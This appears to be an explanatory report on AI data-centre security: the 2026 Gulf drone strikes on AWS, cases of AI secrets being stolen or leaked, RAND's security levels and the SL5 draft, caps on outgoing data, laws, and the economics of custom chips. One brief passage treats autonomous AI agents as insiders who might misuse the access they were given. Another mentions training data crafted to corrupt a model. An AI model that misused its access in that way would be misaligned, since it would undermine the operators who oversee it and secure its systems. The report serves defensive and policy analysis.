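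AWS had built S3, its storage service, to survive the loss of one zone in a region. With two down in the UAE, customers often could not store or retrieve files, and they could not start any new virtual machines in the region. DynamoDB, a database service, also produced many errors, and many other services failed because they depend on it and S3. The web console and command-line tools that customers would have used to move their systems elsewhere also malfunctioned. Later that day AWS confirmed that drones had hit two of its facilities in the UAE and that another drone had landed close to one in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and their power supply, and water from firefighting caused further damage in some places.

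The failures soon affected the public. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's mobile app went down, and Emirates NBD and First Abu Dhabi Bank had trouble with phone or internet banking, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon AWS Data Centres Hit by Iranian Drone Strikes* (2026). The payment companies Alaan and Hubpay reported outages. Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery app, was working again by Tuesday 3 March, but EMARKETER's *Drone attacks on Middle East AWS facilities disrupt UAE digital services, fintechs* reports that some financial firms had problems through Wednesday.

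AWS's engineers got part of the service back by rewriting software while the buildings were still out of action. By 3 March, customers in the UAE could save new files in S3 and retrieve them, and the console mostly worked. Many older files remained out of reach because they were on machines in the damaged zones. AWS's forecasts for a full recovery became steadily gloomier:

| Date (2026) | State of the two regions | What AWS expected |
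|---|---|---|
| 1 March | One UAE zone without power | Recovery "multiple hours away" |
| 2 March | Two UAE zones and one Bahrain zone down | At least a day |
| 30 April | UAE unreliable, Bahrain unavailable | Several months |
| 15 September | Data held only in the first UAE zone, or only in Bahrain, beyond recovery | Further news on the UAE "in the coming months" and on Bahrain in early 2027 |

Further attacks explain part of this decline. On 31 March the IRGC threatened American technology companies in the region, and the next day an Iranian strike damaged Amazon's operations in Bahrain, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (Pattanaik, 2026). *Iran strike damages Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* (Business Today, 2026) adds that the strike hit the headquarters of Batelco, a telecoms company that manages AWS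 systems there. AWS says the whole Bahrain region became unavailable after a second zone failed in April. An internal memo described in *Iranian missile blitz takes down AWS data centers in Bahrain and Dubai* (Tom's Hardware) listed some zones in Bahrain and the UAE as "hard down" and gave no date for their return.

After a ceasefire collapsed in July, Iranian state media claimed that cruise missiles had "destroyed" the Bahrain site in retaliation for the American bombing of an unfinished nuclear plant. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* (2026) reported no effect on Amazon's services, because the company had moved its customers out long before. AWS's September statement on Bahrain mentions only damage in March and April, so the July claim remains unconfirmed. In mid-November AWS still listed both regions as disrupted.

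Most customers recovered by restoring backups or copying their data to other regions while they could. Customers whose only copy was in Bahrain or the first UAE zone lost their data. Backup zones protect against fires, faults and other accidents that usually strike one site at a time. An enemy can hit several sites at once, and Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, blames such simultaneous damage for the failure of the usual safeguards. Keeping copies in another country is safer, but laws that require companies to keep data at home can make this difficult.

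Christian describes the disruption as global, whereas Chan (2026), in *Iran's revenge*, an Associated Press report from the third day, calls it localised and limited. AWS's records fit Chan's description better, showing serious failures across the two regions but only milder problems in worldwide services such as its content-delivery network.

### Were the strikes aimed at AI?

The IRGC claimed responsibility for the March strikes and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Iran's Fars news agency gave a slightly different reason for the attack in Bahrain, which was to "identify the role" of such centres in the enemy's military and intelligence work. This explanation is odd because damaging a data centre does not reveal what was running in it.

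The US military runs an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on AWS, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, but it has not disclosed whether the attacks affected its operations. No public evidence shows that the damaged buildings were used for military work. American Security Project calls the strikes the first publicly confirmed military attack on "AI-capable" data centres. That description is accurate but broad, because these were general-purpose cloud sites. Bedrock, the AWS service through which customers use AI models, was one of scores of services that failed. Iran may have seen the sites simply as large American assets within range.

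Dedicated AI sites may well be the next targets. Tom's Hardware reports that the IRGC has also threatened Microsoft, Google and the Stargate data centre that OpenAI is developing in the UAE. Chan notes that guards, fences and cameras keep out intruders but cannot stop a missile. Brian Levine, a former US cybercrime prosecutor, told Bloomberg Government that data centres can do very little to protect themselves from a bomb dropped by a fighter jet. Large sites are also easy to find, since Koopmanschap and Barten found that satellite images reveal most of them. The same images that would help enforce a treaty could also help an attacker choose targets.

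The risk of attack may also affect where governments and companies want AI infrastructure. The American Security Project suggests that countries might turn to Chinese suppliers if attacks on American-linked data centres continue. This is speculation so far, and a country at risk might equally want more American involvement in the hope that the US would protect it.

### Violence in American disputes

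The American Security Project judges that Americans are the people most likely to physically attack data centres in the United States. Bloomberg Government reported in April 2026 that someone had fired shots at the home of an Indianapolis official who had backed a local data centre. The American Security Project writes that protesters and anti-AI groups have thrown homemade explosives at generators and other equipment outside data centres, and that intelligence agencies expect worse attacks. It doesn't say when or where the explosives were thrown or how much damage they did, so the claim is difficult to assess.

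The motives for these incidents differ from those for espionage or war. People object to data centres because of their noise and their use of land, water and electricity, as well as because of AI, and an attacker with a local grievance may not care what the computers are doing. The targets also include local officials. A council member's house lacks a data centre's guards and cameras, and threats against officials can delay a project as effectively as damage to a building.

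Companies have responded quickly. A security contractor that works for most data-centre operators told Bloomberg Government of an "incredible uptick" in enquiries, and the FBI has been contacting operators more often. Some sites now use robot guard dogs. The Gulf strikes may have caused much of the rise in enquiries, which shows that operators are worried but is weaker evidence of actual violence. There appears to be no public count of attacks on data centres in the United States.

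### Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

An insider committed the best-documented theft of AI secrets. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than two thousand pages of confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the US Department of Justice. The files described Google's TPUs, its GPU systems and the software that links thousands of chips into one machine for training. Ding had access to them for his job, so he did not need to break into a data centre. He had secretly become involved with two technology companies in China. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

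*The New York Times* reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of the company's technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems on which OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and it did not announce the breach at the time.

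Model weights have also leaked after developers shared them with outsiders, rather than through attacks on data centres. In March 2023 someone posted Meta's first LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older model. Neither model was the most capable of its time.

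There appears to be no public case of anyone stealing the weights of a frontier model (one of the most advanced of its day) from the company guarding them. Rivals can catch up in other ways, such as training a model on another model's answers. This method, called *distillation*, requires only an account, not access to the weights. A competitor's sudden progress is therefore poor evidence that it stole the weights.

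The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring, because copying a file leaves the original in place and a state that had stolen a model would have good reason to use it quietly. Victims also have reasons to stay silent. The American Security Project says intrusions at data centres rarely become public because reporting is not mandatory, and OpenAI's breach took more than a year to become known. Ding's case shows that people will take large risks for AI secrets and that a leading company can fail to notice for months. The weights of a frontier model would be worth more to many thieves than the documents he took, because a buyer could use them without first building a training cluster.

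## What would a secure AI data centre require, and what does the law demand?

How much security an AI data centre needs depends on who might attack it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, proposes five security levels for AI companies to protect their models' weights from theft. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to bribing staff or storming the building. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods against other targets. The researchers then estimated how easily five classes of attacker could use each method, and worked out what it would take to stop each class.

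| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor login, regular software updates, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers and encrypted in transit, guarded buildings, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through software that hinders copying, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
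| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Confidential computing, hardware limits on outgoing data, audited hardware, four layers of defence |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network, supervised access for everyone, very few trusted suppliers, eight layers of defence |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. Measures against insiders only start at SL3, so a company at SL2 would have little protection against an employee like Linwei Ding. A company also can't make up for a gap in one kind of defence by spending more on another. For example, if engineers leave a second copy of the weights on a poorly guarded server, a thief can steal that copy however well the first is guarded.

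RAND is less confident about the higher security levels. It defines each of the first four as a system that can "likely" stop the attackers it is meant for, but SL5 only as one that could "plausibly be claimed" to stop most of them. In 2024 it judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state that made the theft a priority. The upper levels are therefore informed judgements that nobody has tested against the attackers they describe.

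The scale also covers only the theft of model weights, so an SL5 data centre could still burn down after a drone strike like those in the Gulf.

### What companies have built and specified since 2024

In May 2025 Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls for its model weights. For example, two people have to authorise access to the weights, and staff computers run only approved programs. Anthropic aimed these controls mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers, which is close to the aim of SL3. It had also installed a preliminary version of one SL4 measure, a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights.

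SL5 is still mostly a written specification. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of a standard, published in March 2026 on behalf of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, as did a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, though contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it. The draft assumes an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. By 2028 or 2029, the task force wants AI companies to be able to put SL5 into operation within six months of deciding to, so it began with the requirements that take longest to meet, such as suitable buildings and chips.

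The design's outer part is a network with no internet connection, which may link several sites. Researchers work and AI models run their experiments there. Inside it are *weight enclaves*, small groups of machines that hold the weights. Each enclave sits in a single building and runs only software that the company has tested and cryptographically signed. The buildings follow American rules for rooms where officials handle secret intelligence, with double-doored entrances that admit one person at a time and shielding against radio emissions that a spy could pick up outside.

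A public chatbot could hardly work this way, but Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a company whose AI is close to doing AI research by itself. Such a company would earn more from what its models discover internally and less from selling access to them, so it could accept far more isolation.

RAND expected SL5 to require help from the national security community. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, later proposed a government-backed effort to reach that level. Nevo argues that AI models will make less well-funded attackers more dangerous.

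### Who can reach the weights

The simplest protection is to give fewer people access to the weights. Some of RAND's experts insisted that a company must cut this number to the low tens, while others considered that unnecessary or impossible. Restricted software can reduce the conflict by letting researchers work with a model without giving them the file of weights. Most want to query the model, train it further or measure what happens inside it, and the software can do all of this for them. For the few tasks that need direct access, a company can require two people to approve, so that no one can steal the weights alone.

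Staff checks are the other half of insider security. Thiergart and colleagues divide employees into five tiers by how much harm they could do. People in the lowest tier get a basic background check. People in the highest tier are interviewed, as are their referees, and accept close monitoring at work and restrictions after they leave. Only they may enter the protected areas without an escort, and they must work in pairs. A private company cannot investigate people as thoroughly as a government can, and the task force is unsure whether its scheme would be enough without government help.

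AI agents can also misuse access that a company has given them. *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), counts autonomous agents among the insiders (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). The OpenAI incident of July 2026 made this a practical concern. The first SL5 draft contains no measures specifically against misaligned AI, although Thiergart and colleagues expect many of its defences against states to work against it too.

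### Protecting weights while a chip uses them

Encryption protects weights on a disk or a cable, but a chip has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them. At that moment, someone who controls the server may be able to copy them from memory. *Confidential computing* is meant to close this gap, and in outline it works as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip, which identifies it.
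2. Before receiving any weights, the chip produces a signed statement of the software it is running. Engineers call this *attestation*.
3. The owner's key server checks the signature and the software, and releases the decryption key only if both are in order.
4. The chip decrypts the weights in a part of its memory that the rest of the server cannot read, and encrypts whatever it sends out.

A dishonest administrator of the data centre would then see only encrypted data. This matters most to AI developers that rent their chips, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, because another company's staff run the machines.

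RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the best next step, but in mid-2024 they did not think it was ready for everyday use. Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in 2026. On Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, memory isolation and code checking depend on the server's ordinary processor, so an attacker who breaks that processor's protections also threatens the GPU. Manufacturers also exclude physical attacks on the chip from the protection they promise. An attacker might also combine several authorised operations to leak data that none of them would leak alone.

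Under one 2024 research design, the owner does not have to trust the ordinary processor. A data centre could also run only a small set of programs verified in advance, which needs no new hardware but complicates engineers' work. Better hardware will take years, so Thiergart and colleagues urge AI companies to press chip designers for it while the next generations of chips are still being designed. A cloud company that designs its own AI chips can add such features itself, while other companies have to persuade a supplier.

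### Checking suppliers

At SL3, RAND expects a company to monitor its whole supply chain, including the air conditioners. At SL4, it also expects auditors to examine the source code of all hardware used on devices with access. At SL5, it expects the company to make components itself or buy them from an extremely reliable source. WilmerHale makes a more modest recommendation, that ordinary developers find out where suppliers design, build, program and update each power, cooling and network system, and who ultimately controls each supplier.

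Buyers can also limit the damage from any one bad component. Thiergart and colleagues want two encryption devices from different manufacturers, in series, on every link between sites, so that if a spy has tampered with one, the other still encrypts the data. They would also quarantine training text from outside until software and people had screened it, because it could contain material designed to corrupt a model. They admit that no known method reliably catches a sophisticated attempt.

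*Firmware*, the built-in software that starts and controls hardware, deserves particular attention because malicious firmware can survive when staff wipe the disks and reinstall everything. Most servers contain a small extra computer, the *baseboard management controller*, which lets staff restart or repair the machine remotely, even when the main system is off. Guo and Tomlinson warn that an intruder who controls it can change how the server starts.

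These checks are harder to carry out in a seller's market. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a think-tank report, points out that customers have little bargaining power because few companies sell the main components. SecurityWeek, describing a Lava Labs analysis, reports that new AI data centres often use less suitable processors with weaker isolation because GPUs are scarce.

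### Limiting how fast data can leave

An intruder who gets past all these defences still has to move the weights out of the building, and they are very large. Suppose that a model has one trillion weights and stores each as an 8-bit number. The file takes up a trillion bytes, which is 1 terabyte or 8 trillion bits. The time needed to send it is:

time = (number of weights × bits per weight) ÷ (bits per second)

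| Limit on outgoing data | Time to send 1 terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |

These are the shortest possible times for a file of that size. A thief who used the whole connection would cut off everyone else and probably attract attention. One who used only a tenth of a 1-megabit limit would need about two and a half years, by which time the model might be obsolete. But thieves could compress the weights first. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) studies how much time this would save, and still describes upload limits as one of the most straightforward and effective defences.

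Unlike most other measures, a cap on outbound data works however the attacker got in, because it limits how much data can leave the building. The limit has to be a physical property of the equipment, since an intruder with administrator rights could raise one set only in software. This is why RAND asks for hardware enforcement at SL4.

The main drawback of capping outgoing data is that it restricts legitimate users. An answer of 1,000 words is about 48,000 bits, so a 1-megabit connection could carry about 20 such answers a second, which might be plenty for a research laboratory's staff. A chatbot with a billion users, each receiving ten such answers a day, would send an average of 5.6 gigabits per second, and at that rate a thief could extract 1 terabyte in 24 minutes. If the company divided its users among a hundred sites and capped each one separately, stealing 1 terabyte from a single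 site would take about 40 hours. Images and video would need much higher limits.

Compression can help the defender more than the thief, because text compresses more easily than model weights. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) therefore proposes that, in public services, a weaker model talk to customers and write the full answers. The weaker model would consult the most capable model only through questions with very short replies, so the machines holding the most valuable weights would send out hardly any data.

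RAND's experts disagreed sharply about caps. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to work with, while others thought them ineffective and ruinous for legitimate use. The calculation suggests that each side may be right about a different kind of data centre. A cap is powerful and causes little disruption at a site that only trains models or serves internal researchers, but at a site that serves the public it either obstructs legitimate use or allows a fairly quick theft.

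Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft links distant data centres with dedicated fibre-optic cables so that they can train one model together, which requires exchanging huge amounts of data. Under the SL5 draft, any transfer between enclaves that exceeds the cap has to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may make such training infeasible, though they speculate that some kinds of training could manage with one exchange of drives a day. They have also asked other experts whether encrypted long-distance links could ever be safe enough against a state, and they might relax the rule if so.

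A cap on outgoing data would not stop an employee from carrying a model out on a drive, or rivals from distilling it through ordinary customer accounts. It gives small models little protection, since one with 10 billion weights could be copied out in 22 hours under a limit of 1 megabit per second. It protects methods even less. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that an engineer can give away some valuable techniques in a brief conversation. A cap also does nothing against sabotage. It mostly buys time, which is useful only if somebody notices the theft. Volt Typhoon's hackers stayed inside some American networks for at least five years, long enough to copy out a model even under a strict limit.

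### How far existing standards go

Most companies do not design their security from scratch. They follow general standards, such as the international ISO 27001 or NIST's catalogue of controls, SP 800-53. In February 2026 the Foundation for American Innovation examined how well the most widely used standards suit a data centre where a single company trains frontier models. It found that much of their content still applies but that their drafters had a different kind of building in mind, and it identified six gaps. NIST published its own draft, numbered SP 800-239, in July. It deals with only some of the six:

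| Gap found in February 2026 | What the July 2026 NIST draft offers |
|---|---|
| Standards concentrate on traffic in and out, but most traffic in a training cluster runs between chips | Constant checks on every user and device, and monitoring of internal traffic, but no method that works at the speed of chip networks |
| An intruder in the management computers can spread across the whole cluster | A detailed account of the threat, and chips that verify firmware before it runs |
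| Firmware and a small number of suppliers add risk | A list of threats, with supply-chain security left to a separate project |
| Checkpoints (saved copies from which training can resume) are also portable copies of the model | Records of who used which model, but checkpoints appear mainly as a way to recover from faults |
| Normal monitoring may not keep up, and stopping a cluster to investigate is expensive | More logging and automated detection, but no plan for responding to stolen weights |
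| Standards rarely cover physical attacks by states or leaking radio signals | Outside the draft's scope |

Guo and Tomlinson acknowledge that their draft is a first step. It covers only the computers, and NIST is dealing with buildings, power, cooling, suppliers and staff in a related project. They started from NIST's earlier work on scientific supercomputers, which is why they give so much space to broken chips and interrupted jobs. Those are real problems in a cluster where hardware fails every day, but they matter less to someone worried about spies.

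Unlike the Foundation's study, the draft also covers data centres that several customers share. In these, the customers, the owner of the model and the operator of the building each have something to protect from the other two. For example, one customer's data might remain in a GPU's memory when the next customer starts using the GPU.

The most important omission is that NIST does not distinguish what a site needs against criminals from what it needs against a hostile state. It recommends logging, human approval before a new model goes into service, and confidential computing. It mentions that some high-security sites can limit the rate of incoming and outgoing data, but gives no figure for the limit. An operator could follow every suggestion and still not know which RAND level it had reached.

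In the meantime, the Foundation for American Innovation suggests that operators start with NIST's strictest general controls and add what is missing. It suggests treating checkpoint storage as highly sensitive, isolating the management network, and preparing for incidents such as stolen weights or a sabotaged training run. The SL5 Task Force also wrote its draft as an addition to SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of controls, so a company that already uses the catalogue can see what else it would have to do.

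### What is guidance and what is law

None of these standards is compulsory in itself. The NIST draft came partly from the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres but imposed no duties on companies. NIST took comments on the draft until 25 September 2026. ETSI, a European standards body, has published a specification for AI computing platforms, TS 104 033. According to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*, it covers the protection of models, datasets and training. It too is voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it.

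Voluntary guidance can become binding through government contracts. The law firm Wiley explains in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that federal contractors already have to apply SP 800-53, and that the government may put SP 800-239 into contracts once NIST completes it. In the defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, Congress told the Defense Department to develop cyber and physical security requirements for the AI it buys and to write them into its procurement rules. These would bind a company that sells AI to the military, but not a data centre with only private customers.

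The United States has no comprehensive law on data-centre security, as Morgan Lewis' *Global Data Center Projects Face Expanding US National Security Scrutiny* (2026) confirmed in June. Several narrower laws apply, and in Europe the rules are more general:

| Rule | What it means for an AI data centre | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US foreign-investment review (CFIUS) | A government committee can examine and restrict foreign stakes, and some property deals near military sites or ports | In force |
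| US Justice Department data-security rules | Limits on access by China and other "countries of concern" to bulk personal data and government data | In force since April 2025 |
| US communications equipment bans | Operators cannot freely buy certain foreign equipment that regulators consider a security risk | In force, with items still being added in 2026 |
| California SB 53 | The largest AI developers must publish and follow a plan that includes how they secure unreleased weights | In force since January 2026 |
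| EU NIS2 directive | Cloud and data-centre companies must manage cyber risks and report serious incidents | In force; national laws were due by October 2024 |
| EU critical-entities directive | Governments identify essential operators | In force; identification was due by July 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Developers of models with systemic risk must secure the model and its physical infrastructure | Duty since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
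| UK critical-infrastructure designation | Government support in emergencies, without new legal duties | Since September 2024 |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Security and reporting duties for larger data centres | Introduced in Parliament in November 2025 |

American federal law mostly regulates who is involved in a data centre. It can keep out a Chinese investor, a banned supplier or a foreign company seeking Americans' personal data. A wholly American data centre with poor security may break none of these rules. The Commerce Department has broader powers over technology from rival countries and once said it was preparing a rule specifically for data centres, but by June 2026 it had not issued a draft.

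NIS2 requires operators to consider physical as well as digital threats, check their suppliers, control access and train staff. After a serious incident, they must send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. The most important companies face maximum fines of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. As a directive, NIS2 takes effect mainly through national laws, and 19 of the 27 member states had not fully adopted theirs in May 2025. NIS2 treats data centres as a service to others, so a company that trains models in its own building, for its own use, may not count as a data-centre provider. It may still come under NIS2 for another reason, such as selling cloud services.

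The critical-entities directive covers physical threats such as sabotage, but the EU exempted digital infrastructure from its main duties, to avoid overlap with NIS2. A government can still name a data centre as critical, which brings the operator under the stricter supervision reserved for essential companies under NIS2.

The UK's designation of data centres as critical national infrastructure put them in the same category as energy and water, but imposed no duties on operators. The bill was meant to impose them. As introduced, it would cover data centres with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if the site serves only its owner. Every large AI cluster exceeds both thresholds, so the bill, unlike NIS2, would clearly cover a developer's private training site. Many of the details depend on later regulations, so operators would not face all the duties as soon as the bill became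 law. China has had such rules for longer. Lee notes that its 2016 Cybersecurity Law required data centres to protect themselves against domestic and foreign threats.

The laws that come closest to protecting model weights apply to developers. The EU AI Act requires an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the most capable models. That word is vague, because protection that is adequate against a criminal gang may be useless against an intelligence service. The EU's voluntary code of practice helps by calling on each developer to state which attackers it intends to stop. SB 53 similarly requires developers to describe their defences but sets no minimum. No law in the table requires a particular RAND level, and a regulator would need a way to check compliance before requiring one.

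### Weighing security against cost and delay

Companies have commercial reasons to protect models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but less reason than society does. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out that a company does not bear the harm that a theft does to national security or to its competitors, and therefore tends to spend too little on prevention. IAPS recommends a standard that starts with current best practice and becomes stricter in stages. Governments could require it when they buy computing services or license exports, and operators could use it to reassure insurers and customers. IAPS also wants AI companies to report attacks and near misses to the government so that officials and rival companies can learn from them.

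Shielded rooms, secure chips and separate management networks are much cheaper to include in a new building than to add to a finished one, and companies are now building at record speed. This is a strong argument for settling the slow, physical requirements early, even while experts disagree about the rest. The argument is weaker for measures such as caps and access rules, which a company can tighten later if the threat grows.

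Spending more does not guarantee safety. IAPS notes that foreign hackers frequently break into high-security government systems. The strictest measures also slow down researchers, and RAND's experts disagreed most about them. A sensible company would probably start with cheap protections, such as removing spare copies of the weights and requiring two people to approve access, which cost little compared with running a whole laboratory on an isolated network.

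In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that the delay was mainly meant to improve the security of the weights and the model's *alignment*, meaning that it behaves as people intend. No incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff to alignment and other safety projects. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as ready to wait longer if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

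Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is roughly 12% to 23% of a 6-to-12-month lead. If a theft would let a Chinese rival close the whole gap, and nothing else mattered, the delay would have to reduce the chance of theft by more than 12 to 23 percentage points to be worthwhile, which is a lot to expect from six weeks' work.

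The actual loss is probably smaller, since research continues while pretraining waits. Anthropic can also use the six weeks to strengthen its defences before the new weights exist. That is long enough to tighten access rules or lower a cap, but far too short to redesign a chip or construct a shielded building. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants a much longer slowdown. Its response, Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but argues that making the risks of AI very small would take many years. The American lead over China is far shorter, so such a long slowdown would probably require an international agreement.

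A company risks falling behind if it waits while its competitors continue, and Amodei would like the law to remove that risk. According to the Associated Press report *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), he proposes that the government block the training or release of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. Inspectors with much the same access as employees would judge a company's safety practices. Such a law would need an agreed measure of security. RAND's levels come closest, but they would have to be much more precise before an inspector could use them to stop a training run.

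## Why do cloud companies design their own AI chips and sell them?

Cloud companies design AI chips mainly to avoid paying Nvidia's prices, which are several times what the chips cost to produce. A company that needs hundreds of thousands of chips can save a lot by designing its own and having them made by the foundry that makes Nvidia's. Some of these companies now also compete with Nvidia to sell chips to others. Google began selling TPUs for use outside its own data centres in 2026, and Amazon plans to do the same with Trainium from late 2027.

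### How a custom chip differs from a GPU

A GPU contains thousands of small processors that can do almost any calculation with many parallel parts, from weather simulation to graphics. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs also have special circuits for multiplying tables of numbers, but a custom AI chip devotes more of its area to these multiplications and less to everything else.

The seventh-generation TPU, called Ironwood, does most of its arithmetic in grids of 256 by 256 multipliers. The chip loads some of the model's weights into a grid and sends data through it. Each multiplier does one multiplication, adds the result to a running total and passes the total to the next multiplier. A full grid therefore does 65,536 multiplications at each step without going back to memory for every number, which saves time and energy. The grid works less well on small or oddly shaped tables of numbers, because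 they leave part of it unused. A 100 by 100 table would fill only 15% of it.

Memory often matters more than arithmetic when a model is answering a question. *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (Dotson, 2026) describes two stages. In *prefill*, the chip processes the user's whole request, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In *decode*, it produces the answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and must read the model's weights from memory again for each token. Ironwood has 192 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory and can read 7.37 terabytes a second, so reading all of it takes about 26 milliseconds. If a model filled that memory and used every weight for every token, a user would get at most 38 tokens a second, however fast the chip's arithmetic was.

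In December 2026 Amazon announced Trainium3SR, a system in which an ordinary Trainium3 handles prefill and a new chip handles decode. The new chip uses *SRAM*, a faster kind of memory built into the chip itself. Dotson reports that Ergo, Amazon's own model, produces 400 tokens a second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 on the combined system. SRAM takes up far more space per byte than high-bandwidth memory, so a large model has to be spread over many such chips. A chip this specialised is also hard to use for anything else.

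Large models need many chips that exchange data constantly. Central switches in Nvidia's 72-GPU Blackwell racks let any GPU quickly reach any other. Amazon links 144 Trainium3 chips into one system, and Trainium4 will allow up to 1,152, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026). Google connects each TPU mainly to its nearest neighbours and can join 9,216 of its Ironwood TPUs this way, though data for a distant chip has to pass through others. These arrangements suit a company that runs a few very large jobs in buildings it designs better than a customer with a few racks.

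Software is probably the biggest obstacle for customers who want to switch from Nvidia. Programmers have written code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, for nearly twenty years, and most AI tools work on Nvidia chips first. TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026) describes two ways Amazon offers to move to Trainium. One automatically converts programs written in PyTorch, the most popular AI framework, into code that should run but may be inefficient. The other gives engineers detailed control over the chip, which Anthropic and OpenAI need because they want the last 5% of its performance. Reactor, a start-up, began moving a model to Trainium in March 2026 and had it running within a couple of months, with help from Amazon staff and a large group of AI agents, but Reactor still does most of its work on Nvidia hardware.

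A specialised chip also risks being unsuited to the AI models in use when it is ready, which may be years after the design begins. Microsoft reportedly designed its first AI chip, Maia 100, more for image processing than for generative AI, and Tom's Hardware says it never ran AI services at scale. A company that had bought GPUs instead could have used them for other work or rented them out.

### When does designing a chip pay?

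Designing a chip costs about the same whether a company makes a thousand or a million. Suppose a bought chip costs $40,000, and a company can have an equivalent one made for $20,000 after spending $500 million on design. The company saves $20,000 on each chip it has made, so it recovers the design cost after 25,000 chips.

The in-house chip may be less useful in practice. It may stand idle because too little software runs on it, or run code that engineers have not yet tuned. If it does only a fraction *u* of the useful work of a bought chip, it replaces only *u* × $40,000 worth of purchases. The company may also have to pay engineers to move its software. The calculation then becomes:

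chips needed = (design cost + software cost) ÷ (*u* × price of bought chip − cost of in-house chip)

| Case | Fixed cost | Saving per in-house chip | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally useful chip | $500 million | $20,000 | 25,000 |
| Extra $200 million for software | $700 million | $20,000 | 35,000 |
| 80% as useful | $500 million | $12,000 | 42,000 |
| 80% as useful, and $200 million for software | $700 million | $12,000 | 58,000 |
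| 60% as useful | $500 million | $4,000 | 125,000 |
| 50% as useful | $500 million | None | Never pays |
| Equally useful, but bought chip falls to $30,000 | $500 million | $10,000 | 50,000 |

The formula also leaves out the extra electricity and floor space that a less useful chip needs to do the same work. Companies must pay the fixed costs again for each generation, although AI may reduce them. AWS says that AI agents ran hundreds of experiments for Trainium4 in under a week, work that used to take months, and made an important circuit 30% more energy-efficient.

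For the largest companies, the cost of design hardly matters. At the rate Broadcom shipped TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, Google would reach 25,000 chips in about three days. The value of *u* matters more to Google, because a chip that costs more than Nvidia's for the same work saves nothing at any volume. A company that needs only 30,000 chips would save $100 million in the simplest case, but would lose $100 million if it had to spend an extra $200 million on software.

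A chip with a much lower price may not be much cheaper per operation. TechSpot cites estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis of $20,000 to $25,000 for a Trainium3 and about $53,000 for a comparable Nvidia GB200. But Trainium3 performs only about half as many 8-bit operations per second as a Blackwell GPU. If the Nvidia price is for one GPU, Trainium3 is about 6% to 25% cheaper per operation.

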